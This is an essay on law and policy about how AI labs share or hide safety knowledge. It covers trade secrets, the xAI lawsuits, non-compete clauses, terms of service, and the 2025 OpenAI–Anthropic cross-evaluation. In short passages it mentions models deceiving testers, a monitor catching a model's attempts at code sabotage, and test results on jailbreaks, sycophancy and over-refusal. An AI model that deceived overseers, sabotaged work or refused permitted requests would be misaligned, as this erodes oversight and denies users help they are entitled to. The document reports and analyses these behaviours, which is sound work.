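Rivalry and secrecy explain why labs withhold information about their own failures better than antitrust law does, because a lab can publish an account of a failure without making an agreement with anyone. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of unexpected, concerning or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and would begin publishing such reports regularly. A lab that keeps a similar case to itself may fear embarrassment, a regulator, or a lawsuit by someone the failure harmed,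 or it may want to hide how it trained the model. Some details are too dangerous to publish, so labs need a private channel to share them.

Antitrust concerns therefore probably explain much of the hesitation over a joint response to distillation, but much less of the silence about failures in training and testing. Rivalry contributes to the hesitation over distillation too. A lab that describes a suspicious pattern may reveal how its detection system works or how many customers it has in a country, and it may not mind much if the copier moves on to a competitor.

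### What evidence would settle it

The Forum could now test the legal explanation by submitting a specific plan for countering distillation to the Justice Department. The department announced in July 2026 that it would again review companies' plans in advance, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division's Business Review Letters* (2026). If the department approved the plan and the members still did not act, antitrust law could hardly be the main obstacle. A failure to apply would be weaker evidence against the legal explanation, because a review takes time, requires the companies to describe their plans, and does not bind private plaintiffs.

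The Forum's own records may offer a rough test of whether legal protection affects what members share. The cybersecurity law of 2015 lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, while the members' agreement was in force. The law had hardly protected warnings about biological risks, so if members sent fewer warnings about cyberattacks during those weeks but as many about biological risks, this would suggest that legal protection matters. The Forum could check this in an afternoon, although six weeks of data from six companies would not prove much.

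The AI security bill before Congress may provide a better test. It would protect some cooperation to counter distillation, so if it passes, researchers could compare how sharing changes on the subjects it covers and on those it leaves out. They would need the Forum to publish figures from before and after the change.

The most useful evidence would come from members' legal departments. Each time one blocked a disclosure, it could record whether the reason was antitrust, a trade secret, a customer contract, or commercial harm. An independent auditor could then publish the totals without revealing individual cases. If most refusals were about trade secrets or commercial harm, an antitrust exemption would do little to reduce them.

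## xAI's trade-secret suits and what they mean for safety knowledge

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer and then OpenAI over trade secrets. KQED reported that Musk folded the company into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. xAI listed safety methods among its secrets, though neither suit was about an attempt to share a safety practice. The rulings help show when a lab is liable for what its new employees know.

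### The suit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers and helped train its Grok models. xAI alleged in its *Complaint* (2025) that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on 25 July 2025. That day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he had renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs to hide the copying.

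xAI noticed in August, during a routine review of its security logs, and said that Li then confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* recounts. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's main claim was that Li had misappropriated trade secrets under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal statute that lets owners sue. It also accused him of fraud, breaking his confidentiality agreement, and violating a California law against taking computer data without permission.

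The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. Until then he also could not discuss generative AI with those companies' employees, suppliers or customers. The order made no exception for safety. Read literally, it would have stopped Li from warning an engineer at another lab about a dangerous flaw in a model.

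OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. The FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of posts by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison per count. When xAI demanded information about his devices and accounts, Li invoked his right not to incriminate himself, and Judge Rita Lin let him do so question by question. xAI's suit against him was still open in June 2026.

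xAI accuses Li of copying its entire source code, which is a long way from remembering why a safety test failed. Still, a researcher tempted to pass on such a lesson without permission would notice how much of the trouble landed on the engineer and how little on the company that had offered him a job.

### The suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI that summer. It alleged that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code, and that a finance executive had brought knowledge of its data centres. Besides the federal trade-secret claim, xAI brought two claims under California law, for interference and unfair competition. In OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike Allegations* (2025), the company replied that California's own trade-secret statute displaces such claims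 when they rest on an alleged theft of secrets. The case turned on the federal claim.

Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence. She refused in March because the company should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

xAI's new complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li had allegedly given while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI had said earlier that no such presentation took place, but at this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law. On 15 June 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the case again, this time without leave to amend. Claims Journal reported her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that a contrary ruling could make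 them liable whenever they did.

### What connects an employee's knowledge to the new employer

In the February ruling, the judge faulted xAI for describing what its former employees did but no misconduct by OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that xAI might have claims against a couple of those employees. To sue OpenAI, xAI needed to allege facts suggesting that the company had acquired, disclosed or used a secret, or had induced someone to steal one. If a new employee uses a former employer's secret on the job, the new employer can also be liable.

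xAI pointed out that the same OpenAI recruiter had messaged several employees over Signal, an encrypted app, and that some had downloaded files while negotiating their offers. The judge found this insufficient. Li never started at OpenAI, so he could not have used anything there. According to OpenAI, even xAI's own complaint said that Fraiture had deleted the files before he joined. Beck Reed Riden note an awkward consequence for xAI: by keeping Li out of OpenAI, the restraining order also kept xAI from arguing that OpenAI had put his knowledge to use. In the firm's view, xAI would have needed something like a recruiter's instruction to bring files, a job offer that depended on them, or signs of its methods in OpenAI's products.

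California law made the suit harder to win. Courts in many other states accept some version of "inevitable disclosure", the theory that a person who takes a similar job at a rival will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California courts reject this theory because it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete clause. They also hold that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation. Hiring a safety researcher from a rival therefore carries less legal risk for a lab in San Francisco than for one in a state that accepts the theory.

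Even a plaintiff with better facts would struggle to prove that a competitor had used its secret in an AI model. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, WeRide persuaded a court partly because a rival had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after WeRide's former hardware chief left, which an expert said was too soon for anyone to have developed it independently. The rival had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof. In another case, the design-software company Autodesk pointed to identical bugs in a competitor's product.

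Safety systems could leave traces of this kind. If two labs' filters wrongly refused the same fifty harmless chemistry questions, a judge might take it as a sign of copying. But the labs might equally have trained their filters on the same public data. AI companies also improve so quickly that a sudden gain in performance is weak evidence of copying.

### When a safety method is a trade secret

In an amended complaint against OpenAI, xAI listed "safety tuning protocols" among its secrets, along with Grok's source code and its data-centre designs. The court never had to decide whether they qualified as trade secrets. A method that makes a model refuse to help with weapons could qualify if rivals would have to spend time or money to match it. The fact that a model behaved badly is less likely to qualify, because the law protects information that others could profit from using, not information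 that would merely embarrass its owner.

xAI said that it had taken reasonable measures to keep its secrets by restricting its code to a small group, monitoring unusual downloads, and making departing staff certify that they had returned or deleted everything. Such internal controls don't protect a copy of a method that a lab gives to a rival. For that copy, a court would probably look for a confidentiality agreement that predated the disclosure, a limited list of readers, and some sign that the lab checked what happened to the method afterwards. A method mentioned in casual conversation at a safety workshop would be much harder to defend as a trade secret.

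Each new recipient also weakens a method's claim to trade-secret status, since a trade secret's value must come from its secrecy. If a lab tells the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum, several of its main competitors know the method, and the remaining value lies in keeping it from everyone else. That might be enough, since smaller labs and foreign developers would still want it.

Knowledge that a method fails can also be a trade secret. Most states, including California, base their trade-secret laws on a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Its official commentary gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. Suppose a lab spends four months training a model to stop lying to its testers, and finds that the model has only learned to lie more carefully. A rival that hears this saves four months and may also avoid releasing a model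 that merely looks honest, so the finding is worth at least as much to the public as to the lab.

Knowledge of what failed is also the hardest kind to leave behind when changing jobs. An engineer can delete a file, but she cannot sincerely propose an experiment she knows will fail. If she steers her new team away from it without saying why, she has arguably used the secret, and nobody could tell from the finished product.

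Employees may use their general skill and experience wherever they work, but courts have no precise test for separating these from trade secrets. Information that an engineer could have learned from a textbook, a published paper or an ordinary job in the field is usually skill. Information that one company produced at its own expense and kept to itself is more likely to be a secret, even if the employee only remembers it. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court may not restrict a person's new job merely because of what the person knows. It needs evidence of threatened misappropriation, which xAI supplied in Li's case with its account of the copied files.

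Companies have a motive to define trade secrets broadly. xAI stated in its complaint that trade secrets protect nearly all of its developments, including "know-how". Its employment agreement goes further and covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Employees may disclose such information only if their job requires it or a company officer expressly approves, and this duty continues after they leave. A lesson from a failed safety test would almost certainly be covered, so a researcher could break the contract by telling a rival something that no court would call a trade secret. Federal law gives whistleblowers immunity for some confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, but not for disclosures to a rival's safety team.

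### A researcher builds a second misuse filter

Suppose a researcher built Lab A's misuse filter, a small model that reads each request and blocks those that seek help with, say, a biological weapon. She joins Lab B, which asks her to build another. What she knows falls on both sides of the boundary:

| What she knows | Probable status | What Lab B can safely do |
|---|---|---|
| How to train such a filter, from her doctorate and published papers | General skill | Use it |
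| Lab A's 40,000 labelled examples of harmful requests | Secret | Write its own examples |
| The ratio of harmless to harmful examples that worked best | Probably secret, if Lab A found it by experiment | Run its own experiments |
| A design that Lab A tried and abandoned | Disputed | Let its own tests decide |
| An attack that someone has described publicly | Not secret | Test for it at once |

Suppose Lab A spent three months finding that its filter made the fewest mistakes with four harmless examples for every harmful one, and one of its researchers then moved to Lab B. If she sets the ratio at four to one on her first morning, Lab B has probably gained three months from Lab A's work. If her new colleagues try every ratio from one to ten and also settle on four, Lab B has its own result. Lab B should keep records of those tests, because the filter would look the same from the outside in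 either case.

Under the reasoning in the xAI case, Lab B did nothing wrong by hiring her or by asking in the interview what she had worked on. It would face more legal risk if her new manager asked for Lab A's ratio, or if she used it at work. A sensible employer would tell her in writing to bring no files, ask her to confirm that she has none, and name a lawyer she can consult before she shares anything that might be a trade secret.

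These precautions could also leave Lab B's users less safe. Suppose her colleagues choose a design that Lab A abandoned because attackers got past it with an unpublished trick. If she keeps quiet, Lab B may release a filter that she knows is vulnerable. She could press for broad testing and hope it reveals the vulnerability, or ask Lab A for permission to describe it. Lab A might take weeks to answer, or refuse. A lab could avoid this problem by promising departing staff in advance that they may report serious vulnerabilities to a named contact at their new employer. The lab would give up a little competitive advantage, but it could ask its rivals for the same promise in return.

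### Sharing a secret on purpose

Labs that want to exchange secret methods can handle most of the trade-secret risk by contract. The agreement should identify what it covers, preferably document by document. A vague promise to keep "safety information" confidential protects the owner poorly and leaves the recipient unsure what it may do with its own ideas.

The agreement should then limit use to safety work, as the Frontier Model Forum's does. That limit is hard to apply to a training method, though, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The firms can make the limit clearer by stating in the agreement whether the recipient may use the method in a commercial product, which is usually why the recipient wants it.

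A log of what arrived, when, and who opened it protects both sides. If Lab B later releases something similar to Lab A's method, it may be able to use the log to show that the engineers responsible never saw Lab A's document, or that its own work came first. The log can equally be evidence that those engineers did read the document or that Lab B's work came later, so a recipient that keeps one must intend to follow the rules.

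Separate teams, like the clean teams that companies use in mergers, can let one lab use another's vulnerability report. One group at Lab B can read Lab A's report, turn it into thirty test prompts, and tell the product engineers only which ones their model failed. The engineers can then fix the weakness without learning anything else about Lab A's system. This does not work for a training method, because the engineers must know the method to use it.

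A licence is better suited to training methods. Lab A could give Lab B permanent permission to use the method in any product, free of charge, while forbidding it to pass the method on. Lab B would then not have to fear being sued a year later over a commercial feature that uses the method. The labs should be wary of requiring everyone to hand back every improvement, since the carmakers' royalty-free patent pool was accused of leaving members little reason to invent.

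Some technology contracts include a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever they remember without consulting the documents. Engineers then don't have to prove where an idea came from. But many safety methods can be described in a sentence, which is easy to remember, so the clause lets the recipient use nearly everything it was told about them.

### Publication and the duty to disclose

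Publishing a method avoids most of this work because the method is no longer a trade secret. Lab B can use it without signing anything, and a researcher who changes jobs can discuss it freely. Publication does not waive patents, and it ends secrecy only for what the owner publishes. A lab could describe how it built its filter but withhold the training examples, which might help attackers and would be the most expensive part for a rival to replace.

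Two sets of rules now require some disclosure. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Under the act, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

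SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, but from 2027 the state office will publish an annual anonymised summary. Other labs will learn from these summaries that incidents happened, but perhaps not enough to prevent another.

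The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter, as xAI did, give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted safety framework and a report on each model covered. They must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They publish summaries of the framework and model reports only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Sensitive commercial information probably includes more than trade secrets. The AI Act requires officials to protect the secrets they receive, so reporting to the AI Office does not end secrecy as publication does.

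In both places, the regulator may see a good deal of information that rivals do not. That works for oversight, but rivals learn safety methods from it only if someone publishes the useful parts or shares them with the owner's consent.

xAI has tested how far trade-secret law can resist such duties. It sued over a different California law, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case proceeded. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025) explains that xAI had not shown that the law would affect its trade secrets, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations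 and hypotheticals". This was a preliminary ruling on one statute, but it suggests that a lab objecting to a disclosure duty will have to identify the secret at stake.

### Whether safety methods should be secrets

The usual argument for trade-secret protection is that it rewards investment. If rivals could take any safety method for free, a lab that spent $20 million developing one would be funding its rivals' safety work too. Protection can also encourage sharing, because a lab that can sue over a breach of confidence risks less by telling a selected rival, and without that protection it might tell nobody. Some details, such as the exact rules a filter uses to decide what to block, are useful to attackers no matter who owns them.

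But a lab's safety methods also protect people who aren't its customers. If Lab B releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, Lab A's customers and employees can die in it too, so Lab A loses something by keeping its filter to itself. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a safeguard works. The incentive argument is weaker for knowledge about failures, because a lab will usually investigate why its own model deceived testers even if it can't keep the findings secret.

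Labs therefore have a fair case for keeping code, training examples and the details of filters secret, but a much weaker one for keeping secret every lesson about what went wrong. Confidentiality agreements like xAI's cover both, and they apply long before any court decides what counts as a trade secret. A lab could change this without new legislation by having an officer approve whole categories of safety findings for release, so that researchers would not need permission for each one.

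## Non-compete terms for employees and for users of AI models

Even if a lab lets its researchers discuss safety findings freely, a non-compete clause can stop them from joining a competing lab that would use those findings. Labs impose a similar term on customers, who must agree not to use a lab's model to build a competing one. Both terms exist for commercial reasons, but they can also restrict people doing safety work.

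### Google DeepMind's clauses in Britain

In April 2025 Business Insider reported complaints about employment contracts at London-based Google DeepMind. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, staff who had worked on key projects such as the Gemini models could not join rivals like OpenAI or Microsoft for months after quitting. Some senior researchers had to wait a year. Google paid them while they waited, an arrangement known as garden leave.

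The complaints were more about lost time than lost money. One former employee asked who would want to sign someone who couldn't start for a year, and called that "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, raised the issue publicly and advised "don't sign these contracts", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. He was not neutral, since Microsoft competes with Google for the same people. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used the restrictions selectively, according to Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025).

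The clauses delay departures to rivals but evidently do not prevent them. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs* (2026) published figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks where technical staff work. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. DeepMind also employs people in California, so these figures do not show how many of those who left had to wait. Zeki's researchers suggested that tighter rules on publishing research had made DeepMind less attractive. Those rules also make departures more important to other labs, because more of DeepMind's knowledge can then reach them only through people who leave.

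California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. A researcher can leave OpenAI in San Francisco on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, as long as she keeps OpenAI's secrets. Since 2024 California has also treated such clauses as void wherever the employee signed them. A DeepMind researcher who moved from London to San Francisco could try to rely on that rule, but an English court might still enforce the clause.

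### Attempts to change the law

In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that would have banned almost all new non-compete clauses and cancelled most existing ones. The commission estimated that 30 million American workers had one. Ada Brown, a federal judge in Texas, struck the rule down that August, two weeks before it was to take effect. She held that the commission had no power to make such a rule and that the rule was unreasonably broad. The commission appealed, but in September 2025, under new leadership, it dropped the appeal and said it would challenge individual employers instead. The loss of the rule changed little for staff at the San Francisco labs, because California law already protected them. Researchers elsewhere in the United States still depend on their state's law.

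English courts enforce a non-compete clause only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate business interests, as Greenberg Traurig's *UK government working paper options to reform noncompete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) explains. A year might well be too long for a junior engineer, but few people want to test that in court against Google. According to Wiggin's *Non-Compete Clauses*, the government has acknowledged that workers may obey even an unenforceable clause for fear of legal action.

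A previous British government announced a three-month limit on non-compete clauses in May 2023 but took no action, according to DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts*. The Department for Business and Trade reopened the question in November 2025 with its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025) lists the options, which include a complete ban, as in California, and a ban only for people earning below a threshold, perhaps £125,140 a year.

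In its February 2026 response, the CMA's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended combining a ban on non-competes below a salary threshold with a time limit above it. Senior AI researchers would mostly earn more than any likely threshold, so only the time limit would help them. A three-month limit would still be a large improvement on a year.

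On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-competes, saying that some companies had gone "too far" (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). AI companies had helped to press for it. In September, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, had published an open letter from 20 founders against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). Finance and consulting lobby groups asked for non-competes to be reformed instead of abolished (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*).

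The UK government has not settled the details of its plans for non-compete clauses. In the barristers' note *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, Crane (2026) wrote that ministers would clearly do something, but that it was not clear what. Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reported that the autumn Budget gave employers little more clarity.

The effect of a ban on non-competes depends largely on how the law treats garden leave. A non-compete applies after a job has ended, but a person on garden leave is usually still an employee serving out a notice period. A ban on non-competes alone would therefore leave a twelve-month notice period untouched. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicted that firms would use more garden leave instead. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government will also look at long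 notice periods. That may matter as much as the ban to researchers at DeepMind, whose complaints covered both non-competes and garden leave.

### How safety practices travel with people

Suppose a lab reports in a paper that its monitoring system caught nine in ten of a model's attempts to sabotage code. An engineer who ran the system may also know that it raised so many false alarms at night that her colleagues stopped reading them. If she joins another lab, she can make sure its system does not fail in the same way.

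Anthropic's founding shows how much expertise can move between firms at once. A group of OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on safety, left and founded the company in 2021, and California law let them start immediately. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had helped develop a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Anthropic used the technique to make its early models more helpful and less harmful. OpenAI and DeepMind had already published it, so the founders mostly brought experience of making it work.

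The same technique made chatbots much easier to sell. People who change jobs carry commercial knowledge along with safety knowledge, and some of it helps their new employer build more powerful models. A non-compete clause is a poor way to slow AI development, even for someone who thinks labs are moving too fast and might see some benefit in a year's delay. It holds back particular people and the companies that want to hire them, while their old employer carries on.

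Garden leave can also keep researchers from jobs that pose no commercial threat to their employer. A researcher on garden leave is still an employee and normally needs permission to work for anyone else. A DeepMind researcher who wanted to join the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models, might have to ask Google to release her early.

### What the research on non-competes has found

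The CMA cites a 1999 article by the law professor Ronald Gilson, who argued that California's refusal to enforce non-competes let knowledge spread among Silicon Valley's companies as engineers changed jobs. In his view, this helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology belt around Boston. The two regions also differed in many other ways that could explain the outcome.

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer used a monthly government survey of households to test part of the theory that Californians change jobs more often because state law does not enforce non-competes. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry moved between employers about 40 per cent more often than the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California also moved more often. In other industries, though, Californians changed jobs no more than people in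 other states, which counts against the legal explanation because the law covered them too.

A legal change in Michigan was a better test. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but a 1985 antitrust reform repealed the ban, apparently without anyone intending to make non-competes enforceable. Employers had not lobbied for the change, so it was unlikely to be a response to something already happening in the job market.

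Marx, Strumsky and Fleming studied the effect of this accident in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). They followed inventors through patent records and counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They compared the change in Michigan with the change in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. Relative to inventors in those states, Michigan inventors became about 8 per cent less likely to move. The fall was larger for specialists in narrow technical fields, who appeal to few employers outside their own industry. AI safety researchers are specialists of this kind, so the average may understate the effect on them.

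The study's data showed a move only if the inventor obtained another patent. Michigan's economy depended heavily on carmakers, though the researchers adjusted for that. A later paper by Marx, Singh and Fleming found that the change also led inventors to leave for states that did not enforce non-competes, and that the most productive inventors were especially likely to leave. That supports the British founders' fear of losing people to California.

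More recent evidence comes from Hawaii, which banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian and colleagues found in *Locked In?* (2022) that the ban raised these workers' mobility by 11 per cent and the pay of new hires by 4 per cent. The CMA also cites a study of Austria's 2006 reform, after which lower-paid workers changed jobs more often, but this is weak evidence about people on AI salaries.

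Researchers have found the knowledge itself harder to trace. Almeida and Kogut (1999) studied semiconductor patents and found that new patents drew more on other local companies' inventions in regions where engineers moved between those companies. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) compared American states that changed how strictly they enforced non-competes and found that a typical tightening reduced patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over the following decade. This suggests that non-competes slow invention overall, even if they encourage some companies to invest more.

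These studies measure job changes, wages and patents, but not safety knowledge. Labs seldom patent a lesson about why a test failed, and a rise in patents could come entirely from more capable products. A new employer may also ignore what a safety researcher knows. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that non-competes reduce the movement of specialists. It is reasonable to infer that they also slow the spread of safety practices, but nobody has measured by how much.

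A better study might compare DeepMind's researchers in London with its researchers in California, who do similar work under different laws. It could record how long people in each group took to start at another lab, and whether that lab then adopted tests or safeguards that DeepMind already used. The sample would be small, and tracking the tests and safeguards would require the labs' help.

### The employer's case

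Employers argue that non-competes protect investment. The CMA acknowledged that a company has more reason to train staff who cannot immediately take their new skills to a competitor, and that the clauses can help protect secrets and research plans. Some evidence supports the point about training. Evan Starr's *Consider This* (2019) found that workers in states with average enforcement received about 14 per cent more training than those in states with none, though their hourly wages were about 4 per cent lower.

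Probably the best safety argument for non-competes is that they may make a company more willing to share information among its own staff. A safety team often needs to know exactly how its colleagues trained a model. If anyone on that team could join a rival next week, managers may give the details to as few people as possible. xAI, a California company, says that it restricts its source code to a small group. In a national survey by Starr, Prescott and Bishara, workers who learned of a non-compete before accepting the job reported receiving more information from their employer than workers without one, but those who learned of it only afterwards did not. The survey cannot show that the clause caused the difference, because companies with more secrets may both share more and use more non-competes.

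The CMA considers non-competes a blunt tool and says that confidentiality agreements and paid notice periods can often protect a company with less harm to workers' mobility. California's labs have attracted enormous investment without non-competes, so it is hard to argue that AI companies need year-long ones. A shorter wait is easier to justify, because a researcher who leaves a month before a release may know things that will be public by the time she starts her new job.

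An employer could also keep non-competes for most staff but make exceptions for safety, for example by releasing people early to join government institutes or non-profit testers. Google says it already applies its restrictions selectively, so this would not require a new kind of contract.

### Terms that stop customers from competing

Labs limit what rivals can learn from their products as well as from their former staff. According to Notebookcheck, Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its Claude models to "build a competing product or service" and from reverse-engineering them. OpenAI's terms likewise bar customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. These restrictions mainly target distillation, which is the training of one model on another's output.

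Testing a rival's model for safety can look much like copying its outputs to build a competing one. If Lab B sends Lab A's model 10,000 requests for help with crimes to see which it refuses, Lab A sees a competitor collecting answers in bulk. If Lab B uses the results only to publish a comparison, it has probably not built a competing product. If it trains its own model to imitate Lab A's refusals, its users may be safer, but it has used Lab A's output to improve a competing product. Such requests may also break rules against misuse, and automated systems may suspend the account before anyone asks what the requests are for.

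Independent researchers face a similar problem. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. Companies would find it harder to extend that promise to competitors, who have more to gain from misusing it.

Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, but the lab can also cut off access, which is quicker than suing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply when one company decides this alone. A rival that depends on ordinary customer access for its safety tests can therefore lose that access at any time.

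### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem by agreeing to test each other's models. Each ran its own internal safety tests, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, which lets any paying customer's software use a model (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then behind ChatGPT.

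Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models, such as filters, where they would have interfered with the tests. An ordinary customer could not have arranged that. This let the testers see how a model itself responded to a dangerous request. The results are weaker evidence of what a real criminal could do, because a criminal would also have to get past the filters.

The main results were:

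| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping hidden instructions secret | Claude models did about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models, or slightly better |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Answering hard factual questions without looking them up | Claude models refused up to 70 per cent; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more answers |
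| Anthropic | Helping with simulated misuse, such as drug synthesis | o3 and the Claude models helped far less readily than OpenAI's other three models |
| Anthropic | Going along with a user's delusions | Most frequent in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |

Anthropic found that o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this about a competitor's product. Heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* adds that o3 refused too many requests.

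The comparisons are rough. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that people had devised to defeat OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, but perhaps only because nobody had looked for its particular weaknesses. Most of Anthropic's tests did not follow OpenAI's advice on how to use its models, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some also required the tester to write the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API did not allow outsiders to do. Better access would have produced fairer results, but it would also have shown each company more of how the other's system works.

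OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities. It found the unfamiliar scenarios useful, including tests of whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing, and concluded that shared testing software would make another round easier. It also said that GPT-5, which it had released about three weeks before the reports, had improved on several of the weaknesses. It did not name a flaw it found and fixed because of the exercise. Anthropic learned that its models were easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models and often declined to answer factual questions.

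These benefits were modest, but the legal risk was also small. The companies published the results, so customers and smaller competitors learned them too. The models were already on sale, so the tests revealed no release plans, and neither company had to hand over a training method. A test of unreleased models would find problems in time to fix them, but it would lose most of these legal advantages.

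### Anthropic restricts OpenAI's access

On 1 August, after the tests but before the reports came out, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. According to Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, Anthropic's spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reported that OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding and creative writing, as well as on sensitive subjects such as child sexual abuse material and self-harm.

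OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", but did not clarify how the restriction would affect that work.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) linked the restriction to the joint exercise, reporting that Anthropic later revoked the access used for the tests. TechCrunch reported instead that the revoked access belonged to a different OpenAI team, and that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba considered the two events unrelated. Zaremba's account fits better with Anthropic's promise to keep allowing safety tests.

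Still, the dispute shows that safety testing is hard to separate from competition. A lab that compares two models' answers about self-harm may be looking for a danger or checking whether its next product is good enough to sell, and the same staff may do both. Anthropic had to judge OpenAI's intent while having a commercial interest in the answer.

Labs could reduce such disputes by signing a contract in advance that gives a named safety team its own account, allows it to send harmful test requests, and defines how its employer may use the results. The terms on using results need the most care. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets members use what they learn to create training data that closes a known safety gap, but a strict ban on competing use might forbid training on the rival's answers even for that purpose. A test agreement could let the safety team write new examples based on the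 weaknesses it finds, but not copy the rival's answers into its training data.

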